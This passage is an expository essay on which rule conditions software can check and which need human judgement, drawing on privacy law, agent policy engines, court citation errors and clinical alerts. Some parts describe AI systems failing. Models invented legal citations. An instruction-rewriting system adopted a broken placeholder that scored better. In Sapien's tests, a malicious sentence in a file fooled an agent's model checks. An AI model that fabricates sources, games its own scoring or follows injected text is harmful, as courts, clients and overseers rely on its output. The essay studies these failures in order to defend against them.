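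The proofs take the log as given, so if a clerk tags a message with the wrong patient's name, the program will reach the wrong verdict by valid steps. They also assume that the log only gains information. An unknown atom can become true or false, but its value can't change after that. Organisations do correct their records, and after a correction the program would have to start again from the full policy instead of the residual.

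The proofs also take the sorting of predicates as given. If someone marks "medically necessary" as objective because the record has a box for it, the program will read the box and drop the question from the residual, so the reviewer won't know there was a question.

### How much of the health privacy rule a program can settle

To estimate how useful the method would be, Garg and colleagues counted the atoms in all 84 clauses of the health privacy rule that deal with sending information. This table shows how many clauses fall into each band:

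| Share of the clause's atoms that a program could settle | Clauses |
|---|---|
| All | 17 |
| At least 80%, but not all | 24 |
| At least 50%, but under 80% | 29 |
| Some, but under 50% | 8 |
| None | 6 |

These figures assume some redesign. As written, 578 of the 881 atoms are subjective, so a program could settle only about a third of the total, and just one clause consists entirely of objective atoms. Garg and colleagues estimate that a little design effort, such as standardising message formats, would make another 402 atoms checkable. A program could then settle 80% of the atoms, leaving 176 for people.

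The redesign may move some of the judgement instead of removing it. If senders have to tag messages that contain information about medications, a program can check for the tag, but the sender must decide whether it applies. This may work well, because the sender knows what the message is for. However, the quality of the check then depends on thousands of quick decisions by people who want their messages to go out.

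The percentages don't directly measure how much work is saved either. Garg and colleagues had no data on how often each clause comes up, so they counted each one once, and they hadn't yet built the software. A clause with nine checkable atoms and one judgement is 90% automatic by this count, but if "and" joins all ten, every case that passes the nine checks still goes to a person. The reviewer saves the time it takes to look up nine facts, which may be anywhere from very little of the work to most of it.

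### Who sorts the conditions

Garg and colleagues sorted the predicates themselves. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) also relies on its researchers' own sorting, in this case of the requirements in three sets of test tasks for AI agents. The researchers found that simple fixed checks could enforce many of the security and safety requirements, often with little downside. One such check blocks every other tool until the user has logged in. The researchers acknowledge that the sorting depends on their own understanding of what fixed checks can do.

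Sorting conditions by hand is practical for a policy with four of them, but harder for a company whose agents have to follow thousands of rules that regulators may revise. One shortcut is to ask a language model which conditions are checkable, and Rhodes tested how well that works.

Rhodes gathered 832 predicates from six sources. The clear cases came from a set of instructions that a program can verify and a set of open-ended requests whose answers need judging. The harder predicates came from the EU's AI Act, guidance from FINRA (which oversees US brokerage firms) and the rules of a credit agent already in use. The sixth source was an artificial set with known answers. Four models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1) labelled each predicate as checkable or as needing judgement. Rhodes also varied the models' instructions and the wording of the predicates, for a total of about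 22,000 labels.

Rhodes measured agreement between models with Cohen's kappa, written κ, the same statistic as in the experiment where Maastricht law students marked open-textured words. Raw agreement can mislead, because two labellers who both say "judgement" 95% of the time will agree on most items even if neither reads them. κ corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

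Of the 231 predicates from the AI Act and FINRA, GPT-4o labelled 41 as checkable and Llama labelled 145, including 39 of GPT-4o's 41. The two models therefore gave the same label to 123 predicates, or 53.2%. Random labelling at the same rates would produce about 41.8% agreement. Cohen's κ, which corrects for this chance agreement, is (0.532 − 0.418) / (1 − 0.418), or about 0.20.

κ for the pairs of models ranged from 0.92 to 0.99 on the clear cases and from 0.20 to 0.50 on the regulatory text. The low end reflects how differently GPT-4o and Llama used the labels. Even if all 41 of GPT-4o's predicates had been among Llama's 145, the difference in rates would have limited κ to 0.23. The two models largely agreed on which predicates were the most clearly checkable but disagreed about where to set the threshold. Rhodes makes a similar point about most of the pairs.

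An automated system depends on where the line between checkable and judgement conditions is drawn. A model *over-claims* when it labels a judgement condition checkable, and *under-claims* when it labels a checkable condition a matter of judgement. On the regulatory text, Llama over-claimed on 37% of the judgement conditions and Sonnet on 22%, while GPT-4o under-claimed on 74% of the checkable ones and Opus on 54%. GPT-4o's apparent caution did not carry over to the credit agent's rules, where all four models leaned towards over-claiming and GPT-4o had the highest rate, at 71%. Rhodes attributes this to the rules' mentions of database fields such as "customer_consent_logged", which make them look like simple lookups.

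The direction of the error is more believable than its size, because the 71% is based on only 24 judgement conditions. Twenty of those came from rules that call for both a fixed check and judgement, and Rhodes counted them as judgement. On the four that need judgement alone, GPT-4o was still the worst, with three wrong, and Opus was the best, with one wrong.

### Would better instructions help?

To test whether the models disagreed because the instructions were too vague, Rhodes wrote a much longer version with a step-by-step procedure and eight worked examples. The share of predicates on which the models split fell from 65% to 34% for the AI Act but stayed at 33% for the credit agent's rules.

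With the longer instructions, the models agreed on 71 regulatory predicates they had previously disagreed on, but the agreed label was correct for only 57.7% of them. Labeling all 71 checkable would have been correct for 74.6%. When Rhodes replaced the eight examples with eight others that were just as correct, the accuracy of the new agreement rose to 75.9%. A company that wrote its own examples could not easily tell whether it had picked a good set.

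"Correct" here mostly means matching another language model's label, because Rhodes used a model to assign the reference labels for the regulatory text. As a check, one person sorted 53 whole FINRA rules without seeing any model's answers. Agreement between the models was again only moderate, with κ between 0.34 and 0.48, but this time they all labelled fewer rules checkable than the person did. GPT-4o labelled 4 as checkable, while the person labelled 20.

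GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 both date from 2024, and the strongest models of late 2026 might do better. Rhodes also tested one model trained to reason before it answers, and it over-claimed on 92% of the agent's judgement conditions. That model was small, with 14 billion parameters, so its result is weak evidence of what the best systems can do.

People aren't obviously better at this. The Maastricht law students also agreed poorly at first, though their task was too different for a direct comparison. They could discuss their lists afterwards, however, and an organisation can arrange the same thing. It could ask several people to sort its conditions separately, then discuss their lists, and treat any condition they still can't agree on as a judgement condition. This errs on the side of too much review, but the extra cost shows up in the budget. Wrongly marking a judgement condition as checkable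 is harder to notice, because the resulting passes look like any others.

### Testing the check instead of trusting the label

Rhodes also proposes a remedy called COVER, which works in two stages. The four models first label each condition, and the conditions that all four label checkable become nominations. On the regulatory text, 97.0% of the nominated conditions were checkable, but these were only about a fifth of all the checkable conditions. On the credit agent's rules, the models shared the same bias, and the share of nominations that were checkable fell to 82.9%.

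For the second stage, Rhodes first tried having a model write the check that a condition implies and accepting the check if its results matched those of a model acting as judge. Checks that matched the judge on one set of cases also matched it on new cases, but the share of truly checkable conditions among them did not rise steadily. Agreement with the judge was the wrong measure, because a check can reliably reproduce a model's judgments on a question that no fixed check can settle.

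The final version of COVER tests the check itself. A model writes a small program that takes named values from the record of what the agent did and applies a rule to them. The program has to pass four gates:

- **Structure.** The program can't simply return a single value. A check that reads a field called "disclosure_adequate" and reports what it finds has left the whole question to whoever filled in the field.
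- **Groundedness.** The values must come from fields that the surrounding system produces and the agent can't write.
- **Sensitivity.** Changing at least one of the values must change the result in some case. Otherwise the check would pass or fail everything.
- **Invariance.** The result must stay the same when the record is reworded without changing its meaning. This matters because a model reads the values out of the record.

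The groundedness gate catches the models' most confident mistake, which is to treat a condition as checkable when the evidence for it comes from the agent itself. For example, one rule forbids the credit agent to record consent that a customer didn't explicitly give. The agent fills in the consent field, so COVER rejects a check that relies on it, even if all four models nominated the condition. COVER would accept a payment confirmation from the bank's own system, because the agent can't edit it.

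Rhodes ran COVER on the agent's 73 conditions, using 36 invented records of agent activity. The gates admitted 20 conditions, 17 of which were checkable (85.0% precision), and removed 27.4% of the calls to a model judge. Unanimous nomination by the four models, without the gates, admitted 41 conditions at 82.9% precision and removed 56.2% of the calls. The gates rejected five of the seven uncheckable conditions that the models had unanimously nominated, but they also rejected many checkable ones.

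With only 20 admitted conditions, the 85.0% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 64% to 95%. Admitting all 73 conditions without a test would have given 67%, which is inside that range, so the result doesn't establish that the gates work well. Rhodes reports that the gates missed their target of beating unanimous nomination on precision while removing a similar number of calls. The savings aren't in human work either, because COVER sends the conditions it rejects to a language model.

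A check can also pass every gate and still test only part of its condition. One of the agent's rules imposed three duties, but the program written for it tested only one. Someone who understands the rule has to compare it with the program to notice the omission.

### How current systems divide the work

Many companies already enforce their fixed rules with a *policy engine*, a program that stores rules separately from the software they govern and answers questions such as "may this user open this file?". Nguy (2026), in *Which Rules Matter Now?*, points out that Open Policy Agent, a widely used engine, needs the facts in machine-readable form before it can start. Somebody also has to work out which policies apply. If an employee proposes to send two weeks of customer-support transcripts to a new AI vendor, the company's procurement, privacy and security rules may all apply, along with a rule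 nobody remembers about deleting temporary copies. Nguy suggests using text similarity to find the relevant policies, but hasn't yet tested the idea.

Some products start from ordinary language instead. "Automated reasoning checks" from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, translate a question and answer into logic and test the claims in them against a policy. Besides "valid" and "invalid", a check can return "satisfiable", which according to AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckSatisfiableFinding* means that a claim could be true or false depending on assumptions the text doesn't supply. This is much like an unknown atom in Garg and colleagues' logs. Another result, "translation ambiguous", is described in AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckTranslationAmbiguousFinding* and covers text that has several valid logical readings. According to AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*, the system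 returns it when its confidence in a translation is below a set threshold, to avoid giving a verdict that may be wrong.

If a customer tells the insurer's chatbot that her clinic sent the request "within a month", the check might come back as ambiguous, since a month could be 30 or 31 days. This warning is useful, but it concerns the meaning of the sentence, not the type of condition. Suppose she writes, "My scan is medically necessary and the clinic met all the other conditions, so am I covered?" That translates easily into logic. AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckValidFinding* defines a valid claim as one that the premises imply, and hers imply that she is covered. A company that took "valid" to mean "approved" would approve the scan on her word.

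Tools can also make the mistake of using a language model to judge conditions that code could check. Sharma and colleagues' tool for scoring AI agents extracted 36 rules about the order of steps from an airline agent's instructions. One forbids the agent to write to the customer in a message that also uses a tool. A few lines of code could check this from the log, but the scoring tool has a language model judge it.

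### Letting a model narrow but not widen

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, combine both kinds of check in a policy engine for AI agents that they built at Google. Before the agent starts a task, a language model writes a policy for it, using only the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. The agent can take only the actions that the policy permits. If the user asks it to summarise a file of notes and email the summary to Alice, the policy lets it read that file and send one email to Alice's address.

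Fixed checks can enforce all of this, but they can't tell whether the email is a faithful summary. For that, the policy can have a language model read only the notes and the draft and answer yes or no. The model's answer can narrow what the fixed rules permit but never widen it. If a malicious sentence in the notes causes the model to wrongly answer "yes", the agent still can't email anyone except Alice.

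Tiffany and colleagues tested the engine on two collections of agent tasks, AgentDojo and the longer Toolathlon. The policies used an average of 0.6 of these model checks per task on AgentDojo and 1.03 on Toolathlon, so fixed rules did most of the checking. To measure security, the researchers assumed that an attacker had taken over the agent and could fool every model check. The fixed rules alone still prevented 93% to 95% of the attacks on AgentDojo, depending on the model, and 65% on the full Toolathlon set. Of the attacks that remained possible, 82.1% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon depended on the meaning of some text, which fixed checks can't decide. Better fixed rules could prevent some of the others.

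Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reached a similar rule after months of running systems that automatically rewrite their own instructions, mostly for reviewing contracts and checking legal compliance. In Wahi's design, a change needs approval from both a set of fixed checks and a model, so the model can't overrule a rejection by the fixed checks.

Wahi also describes a failure caused by treating missing ratings as real ones. While trying to improve a model that rated code from 1 to 5, an early version of the system replaced the model's entire scoring guide with a placeholder, and the model stopped giving ratings. The software recorded each missing rating as a 3, which happened to be closer to the human average than the model's real ratings had been. The measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system adopted the placeholder. If the software had recorded the missing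 ratings as unknown, as Garg and colleagues' method would, it would not have measured an improvement.

The rule that a model may only narrow what the fixed checks allow suits an AI agent because a refused action usually does little harm. Sapien explains each refusal to the agent, and on Toolathlon the agent resolved 84% of refusals within one retry. If an insurer used the same rule, the model could never approve a scan that the fixed checks had ruled out, but it could refuse the warehouse worker's scan by itself. She can't change the condition of her back and try again. For her the dangerous error is a wrongful refusal, so a physician would have to review any refusal by the model before the insurer acted on it.

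## Legal interpretation

Hart thought anyone could apply the rule "no vehicles in the park" to an ordinary car without asking why the rule exists. A camera and a list of vehicle types would seem enough to enforce it. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller disagreed with Hart in 1958. He imagined that some residents want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial, while others think it would be an eyesore and object that the rule bans vehicles. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but if the ban exists to keep visitors safe, putting the truck on a pedestal does not conflict with that purpose.

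Courts also have to consider precedent, the earlier decisions that bind or guide them. Suppose a pilot lands a plane on the park's lawn. Most people would call a plane a vehicle, and landing one among picnickers is dangerous, so the rule's text and purpose both count against the pilot. The pilot's lawyer could cite *McBoyle v. United States*, where the US Supreme Court held in 1931 that a stolen plane wasn't a "motor vehicle" under a federal theft law. The city would answer that the Court was interpreting a criminal statute with different wording and a different aim. A program can retrieve the case, but a person has to decide whether its reasoning applies to the park rule.

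### How people apply the rule

Hart and Fuller disagreed partly about how people actually use rules, which experiments can test. In one experiment, 200 volunteers, about half of them with legal training, read stories about four rules, including the ban on vehicles and a ban on shoes in a house. Some characters broke only a rule's wording, for example by wearing brand-new shoes indoors. Others defeated only its purpose, such as by walking in with muddy bare feet. Volunteers had an estimated 62% chance of calling an act a violation when it broke only the wording, and a 22% chance when it defeated only the purpose. Those with legal training showed the same pattern.

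This preference for the wording depended on what else the volunteers were asked. Another 364 people rated similar cases on a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 meant they strongly agreed that the person had broken the rule. Those who were also asked whether the person deserved blame gave an average of 4.58 to acts that broke only the wording and 3.45 to acts that defeated only the purpose. Without the question about blame, the averages were 3.46 and 3.54. People seem to judge whether a rule was broken by its wording when they can express their disapproval separately. An organisation could therefore get different answers from its reviewers by adding a question to the form.

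The meaning of a rule's words can itself be hard to determine. A judge who wants to know what "vehicle" means to ordinary people can consult a dictionary or search a corpus, a large collection of texts that shows how people use a word. In *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, Tobia (2020) compared both methods with people's own understanding. In the first experiment, 206 people decided whether each of ten things was a vehicle. One group relied on what they already knew, a second had only a dictionary definition, and a third had only corpus evidence, such as the words that most often appear near "vehicle". For the second and third groups, Tobia replaced "vehicle" with the made-up word "ailac" so that they couldn't use their own knowledge of the word.

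Most people in the dictionary group, and most who relied on their own understanding, counted bicycles, planes and golf carts as vehicles. The corpus group mostly excluded all three, and only about half of them counted a bus. Tobia attributes the difference to definitions being broad, while everyday writing about vehicles is mostly about cars. The results were similar when 96 US judges, 232 law students and 201 other people considered a longer list of 25 things. All three populations split about evenly on whether a canoe is a vehicle. In a further experiment, 2,835 people considered ten words, including "weapon" and "furniture", and the methods again gave different answers.

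A park authority could program its gate with either method and get consistent results. A dictionary-based program might stop people on roller skates, while a corpus-based one might let golf carts through. Tobia suggests that the broader meaning suits a ban on "any and all vehicles" and the narrower one a ban on "cars, trucks, and other vehicles", but someone has to decide which meaning to use. The experiments also tested only what counts as a vehicle. An ambulance plainly does, but few people would want the gate to stop it.

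Telling the program the rule's purpose would raise a similar problem, because people have to work out what the purpose is. *Purposes in Law and in Life* reports four experiments with lawyers and laypeople. The experiments found that people's ordinary idea of a law's purpose matched neither the original intentions behind it nor the morally good ends it could serve.

### Whether a case exists and what it supports

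When lawyers cite a case, they imply that it exists and that it supports their argument. Software can check whether the case is in a database and whether any quoted words appear in the decision. But someone has to read the decision and consider how far its reasoning extends to judge whether it supports the argument, and the opposing lawyer may well disagree.

Language models have made all three kinds of error common. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 injury claim against an airline. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's online database, reports that the passenger's lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court asked about the decisions, the lawyers submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. A search of a legal database would have shown within minutes that the cases didn't exist.

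A search for case names would not have exposed the citation errors in a dispute before the Delaware Court of Chancery (2025). The petitioner, who wanted an order for the disclosure of documents, cited a real case, *Terramar*, that had nothing to do with disclosure. He also attributed a sentence about unilateral delays to another real case, which concerned a request for an arrest warrant. The judge could not find the sentence in any court's decisions.

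In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a later case before the same court, a lawyer used an AI tool to revise a brief, and the other side pointed out that the brief contained invented quotations. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer then filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Software that looks up cases and searches for quotations would have found nothing wrong with those passages, because the cases were real and the brief no longer claimed to quote them.

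Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that Damien Charlotin, who runs the database, had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026. The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI tools. This fits an analysis described in UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, although that analysis concerned scientific sources, not court decisions.

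The decline may be smaller than it looks for errors that can be found only by reading the cited case. With few exceptions, the database includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, so it misses errors that courts overlook. A judge's clerk can quickly discover that a cited case doesn't exist, but has to read a real case to discover that a brief misdescribes it. When the database held about 1,800 cases, Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) counted roughly 1,500 instances of invented case law, 750 of misrepresented case law and 500 of false quotations. If better models mostly eliminate the invented cases, the remaining errors will be harder to catch.

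US federal courts hold the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for errors in it. Under Rule 11(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe existing law supports the legal arguments or there is a serious argument for changing the law. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas applied this rule to five lawyers for the company Lexos, whose filings contained AI-generated citations that nobody had checked. The court found that all five had violated the rule by signing, but released one of them from further sanctions.

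Delegating the check or repeating it with the same tool is risky. The lawyer who signed the *Leiske* brief chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. After his clerk found invented quotations in a draft, a Louisiana lawyer asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to fix them and filed the result without reading it. According to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), the judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

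Courts respond differently. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware declined to sanction a lawyer who quickly disclosed his mistakes. After the *Terramar* episode, the Delaware Court of Chancery issued an *Order Requiring Certification on Use of Generative AI* (2025) to the petitioner. One firm whose lawyer had filed false quotations now requires a copy of the decision behind every quotation (Langham, 2026). The copy makes the wording easy to check, but a lawyer still has to read enough of the decision to know what the quoted words meant in context.

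Courts' harshest response to false citations falls on the client. National Law Review's *Don't Let Your Lawyer's AI Problem Become Yours* (2026) describes a New York federal lawsuit in which a lawyer kept citing false cases despite several warnings, until the court ended the suit by entering default judgment against his client.

### Debt cases in Los Angeles

A default judgment decides a case without a contest, usually because the defendant never responded. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) examines how well people check requests for such judgments at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States. The plaintiffs were debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and sue to collect them. Defendants respond in only 6% of the court's debt collection cases, so there is usually no opposing lawyer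 to notice a mistake. Court staff review up to 30,000 of these requests a year and spend about four minutes on each. The files in the study averaged about 55 pages.

Checking the legal requirements can require judgment, even though they look mechanical. For example, the plaintiff must state the date of the last payment, support it with evidence in a sworn declaration, and have sued within four years of that date. A program can easily compare two dates, but the payment date may be on a scanned account statement somewhere in the file, and a reviewer has to find it and decide whether the statement is adequate evidence.

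Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgment. Trained law students checked each case against detailed guidelines, which took about 14 minutes on average. Three students checked every case independently, and the majority answer on each requirement became the reference. The audit found three kinds of error:

- In 4% of cases, a major defect should have prevented the judgment altogether. The debt might have been too old, for instance, or there might have been no adequate evidence that the plaintiff owned it.
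- In 10%, inconsistencies between the complaint and the later request should have reduced the amount.
- In 32%, the plaintiff should have had to correct errors before getting a judgment.

At 30,000 requests a year, a 4% rate would mean about 1,200 judgments that the court should have refused. The court's review seems to have caught very few of these defects. The researchers drew 92 of the cases from all requests for default judgment, not just successful ones. Six of these had defects that should have prevented judgment, but the court rejected none of the 92 for failing a requirement that the audit checked.

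The students who did the audit didn't always agree either. The table shows how often they gave the same answer, with Cohen's κ to correct for chance, and how accurate other law students were in the experiment that followed.

| Requirement | Auditors' agreement | κ | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date, and suit within four years | 88% | 0.60 | 78% | 88% |
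| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 92% | 0.50 | 86% | 95% |
| Debtor's last known address | 95% | 0.77 | 85% | 92% |
| Chain of owners of the debt | 97% | 0.65 | 88% | 93% |
| Amount requested is consistent with the complaint | 90% | 0.61 | 90% | 91% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 100% | None | 95% | 98% |
| Valid sworn declaration | 100% | None | 97% | 99% |

The κ values are much lower than the raw agreement because defects were rare. The last two requirements have no κ because the auditors marked every case as valid. These results show that people can disagree when reading a file for a date or a balance, even with detailed guidelines and no time pressure.

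Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without an AI assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, spending up to ten minutes on each. The assistant used the language model GPT-4.1 to recommend "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for every requirement. Before making a recommendation, it extracted supporting quotations and tables, and software confirmed that these appeared in the file. The student could click through to the original page.

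Students with the assistant were 25.9% faster and, in relative terms, 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%, so errors fell by nearly half. The largest gains were on the written-off balance, the payment date and the address, where the reviewer has to search many pages for a specific fact. Confirming a date is much quicker when the assistant has already found the page.

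Much of the improvement came from students rejecting fewer valid claims. Without the assistant, fewer than half of their rejections over the payment date were right. The evidence that the assistant helps people catch serious defects is thinner. Students working alone caught 8 of the 11 defects that should have barred judgment, and students with the assistant caught 9. Assisted students caught 17 of 18 inconsistent amounts, compared with 11 for students working alone, but Worledge and colleagues caution that this difference comes from only one or two cases. Both groups missed half of the defects in the chain of ownership.

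The ten-minute limit may have favoured the assistant. When time ran out, the software marked any unanswered requirement as satisfied, and students without the assistant were more likely to run out of time. But those students had a checklist and more than twice as much time as court staff, so they were probably a tougher comparison than the court's ordinary review.

The researchers also looked for over-reliance, in which a reviewer accepts a wrong recommendation on a question that people working alone get right. Assisted students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes, but they showed some over-reliance across the requirements, even though every recommendation came with evidence. The benefits of following good advice outweighed these losses. Assisted students were also slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, although the difference wasn't statistically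 significant. The experiment lasted four hours, so it can't show whether people would check as carefully after six months of mostly correct recommendations. The researchers plan a year-long study with the court.

The requirements are also open to interpretation. Several judges at the court are considering a stricter reading of the rules on hearsay, which limit the use of second-hand evidence. If they adopt it, files that now pass could fail even though the statute had not changed. Worledge and colleagues built the assistant so that staff could edit each requirement separately, but they acknowledge that putting a court's current practice into software makes that practice harder to change.

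### Asking a language model what the law means

The Los Angeles assistant looked for evidence on questions that lawyers and court staff had already framed. Some judges have instead asked language models to interpret the words of a legal text. In 2024, for example, the US appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under an insurance policy. A model's training data contains far more ordinary English than any judge has read, so its answer might seem good evidence of ordinary meaning.

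In *Not Ready for the Bench* (2025), Abhishek Purushothama, Junghyun Min and colleagues asked language models how legal wording applied to different facts, and varied the format of the question. Some changes in format led to very different conclusions. The models' answers also correlated only weakly to moderately with people's judgements, depending on the model and the format. A judge who asks a question once can't tell that another format might have changed the answer, because each answer looks equally confident.

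Newer models may be more consistent. The analysis described by UA.News retested 50 published quirks of language models and found that nearly half had mostly disappeared, on average about 16 months after researchers first described them. But even a perfectly consistent model could leave its choice of interpretive method unexplained. Tobia's dictionary and corpus methods can each give the same answer every time and still disagree about a golf cart, and a model whose answers always matched one method would provide no reason for preferring it to the other.

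Models look more reliable when they have a full set of legal materials instead of only a question about a word. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetically the materials portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent, and the defendant's portrayal had little effect on its decisions. The judges were influenced by the portrayal but not by precedent. Posner and Saran tried to prompt the model to decide more like the judges, without success.

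Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), tested GPT-5 on a dispute over a car accident in which the court had to choose which state's law applied. A fixed rule governed the choice in some versions and a flexible standard in others. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the 61 federal judges who had worked on the same case did so 52% of the time.

Legal scholars call this way of deciding *formalist*, because it applies the law as written even when the result seems unfair. There is a good case for it. Two people with the same claim should get the same result, whichever of them the judge likes, and people can plan around a rule only if they know that courts will follow it. In Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?*, the law professor who ran the vehicle experiments suggests that the text may also help people with different views to coordinate.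 If a formalist decision has a bad result, the legislature can see why and amend the law.

One argument against formalism starts with Fuller's example of a truck mounted as a war memorial in a park that bans vehicles. A judge who orders the truck removed applies the rule correctly but achieves nothing useful, and residents may wait years for the city council to amend the rule. The lawmakers may also have expected some leniency, as with speed limits. On this view, GPT-5 may differ from the judges partly because it lacks their skill in recognizing when to make an exception.

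Which side is right depends largely on why judges depart from the law. A judge who lets the truck stay because it endangers nobody serves the rule's purpose. In the war crimes experiment, the judges seem to have responded to how likeable the defendant was, which had no bearing on the legal question, so their departures are poor evidence of wisdom. The car accident is harder to interpret, because a 52% score shows that judges often missed the result the experimenters considered correct, but not whether they were careless or had reasons. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, notes that the legal correctness of an opinion is inherently hard to measure.

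The experiments therefore support using a model to work out what a formalist reading of the law requires, at least where the materials are complete and the law is fairly clear. A judge who wants a different result would then have to give reasons that an appeal court can examine. The judge could reasonably point out that the truck is on a pedestal and can't hit anyone, but sympathy for the veterans who proposed the memorial would not be a good reason.

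## Clinical judgement and medical necessity

Doctors also work from written rules. A clinical practice guideline usually covers one disease, so a patient with several diseases falls under several guidelines at once. Following all of them can be bad for that patient, even when each one is sound for someone with only the disease it covers.

### One patient and five guidelines

In *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients*, Boyd, Darer and colleagues (2005) applied every relevant guideline to an imaginary 79-year-old woman with high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes, osteoporosis, osteoarthritis and a chronic lung disease. They tried to keep her treatment simple and cheap by choosing generic drugs with few daily doses, and drugs that treated two conditions at once. The plan still included 12 drugs, with 19 doses a day at five different times, plus a weekly tablet. The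 drugs cost $406.45 a month without insurance. The plan also gave her 14 other tasks, such as protecting her joints and exercising on most days.

Some of her drugs work against each other. Naproxen eases her joint pain but can raise her blood pressure and weaken the diuretic she takes to lower it. The diuretic may in turn make one of her diabetes drugs less effective. Aspirin, which she takes because of her diabetes, makes bleeding more likely when combined with naproxen. A program that checked her prescriptions against each guideline separately would find nothing wrong. The guidelines can also contradict each other on exercise. If diabetes has damaged the nerves in her feet, the osteoporosis guideline still recommends weight-bearing exercise, while the diabetes guideline cautions that some patients with advanced nerve damage should avoid it.

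Software can already look up known drug interactions, and experts could write guidelines for combinations of diseases, but there are many combinations to cover. Boyd and colleagues reviewed guidelines for nine common diseases, which can form 36 pairs and 84 groups of three. They expected guidelines for such combinations to be unwieldy and based on scant evidence. A later review, *Canadian guidelines for clinical practice*, found that 15 of 16 guidelines gave specific advice for patients with one additional condition, but only three gave it for patients with two additional conditions.

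Even with better evidence, the right treatment would depend on what the woman wants. None of the nine guidelines covered how to weigh her comfort now against benefits years later. She might prefer to take fewer pills and accept a somewhat higher risk of breaking a hip at 88, and her doctor could reasonably agree. Drugs and guidelines have changed since 2005, so the example is more useful for showing how sound rules can conflict than for estimating how often today's rules do.

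### What happens when doctors depart from a rule

Boyd and colleagues warned that paying doctors for following single-disease guidelines would penalise those who adjusted a plan like this one. A payment scheme can avoid that by letting doctors record medical exceptions, but doctors might then use them as excuses. Stephen Persell and colleagues tested whether this happened at one medical centre. The study covered seven months of 2008, according to Cardiovascular Business' *AIM*. Doctors could record exceptions to 16 quality measures for chronic disease and prevention, and a panel of their peers judged each one.

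Global Family Doctor's *Medical exceptions to quality measures are usually justified* (2010) reports that doctors used the tool 650 times, 36 of them without any medical reason. The panel judged 93.6% of the other 614 exceptions appropriate, 3.1% inappropriate and 3.3% uncertain. Doctors changed the patient's treatment in eight of the 19 inappropriate cases after the panel told them about the exceptions. Each review took less than five minutes, but it took 65 reviews, or up to about five and a half hours, to get one change in care. The doctors had no money at stake, and they might use exceptions more freely if their pay depended on the scores.

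Clinical judgement looks less reliable in studies of drug alerts. Hospital software can warn doctors when a drug they are prescribing may interact with another. In 36 primary care practices linked to two Harvard hospitals, doctors and other prescribers overrode 60% of 24,849 such alerts over three years. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) sampled eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and judged 68.2% of the 496 appropriate. Prescribers had to choose a reason from a list to override an alert. In 121 of the appropriate overrides, they chose "will monitor as recommended", but the records show that only 43 of those patients got the monitoring.

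Results elsewhere vary widely. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 29.4% to 100%. The lowest figure comes from *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, which examined 300 overridden alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys, most of them from frequent overriders. Reviewers within each study mostly agreed with one another (κ between 0.79 and 0.97), but the criteria for "appropriate" differed from study to study, which probably explains part of the spread.

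*Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025), a study at a German university hospital, helps to explain the rest. Pharmacists checked 647 alerts, nearly all of which the software had classed as severe. The content of 535 alerts (82.7%) was correct, but only 105 of those were relevant to the patient. For example, the software correctly warned that candesartan and spironolactone together can raise potassium to a dangerous level, but the pharmacists considered the alert irrelevant for a patient whose potassium was normal.

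On those figures, a doctor who overrode all 647 alerts without reading any of them would have been right about 84% of the time. The share of appropriate overrides therefore depends heavily on how good the alerts are, and a high share is weak evidence that anyone exercised judgement. It also hides the harm from dismissing alerts that matter. If 16 of every 100 alerts matter and a doctor overrides 90 and accepts ten, the doctor dismisses at least six that matter. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains that after enough false alarms, overriding becomes a habit and clinicians miss the real warnings.

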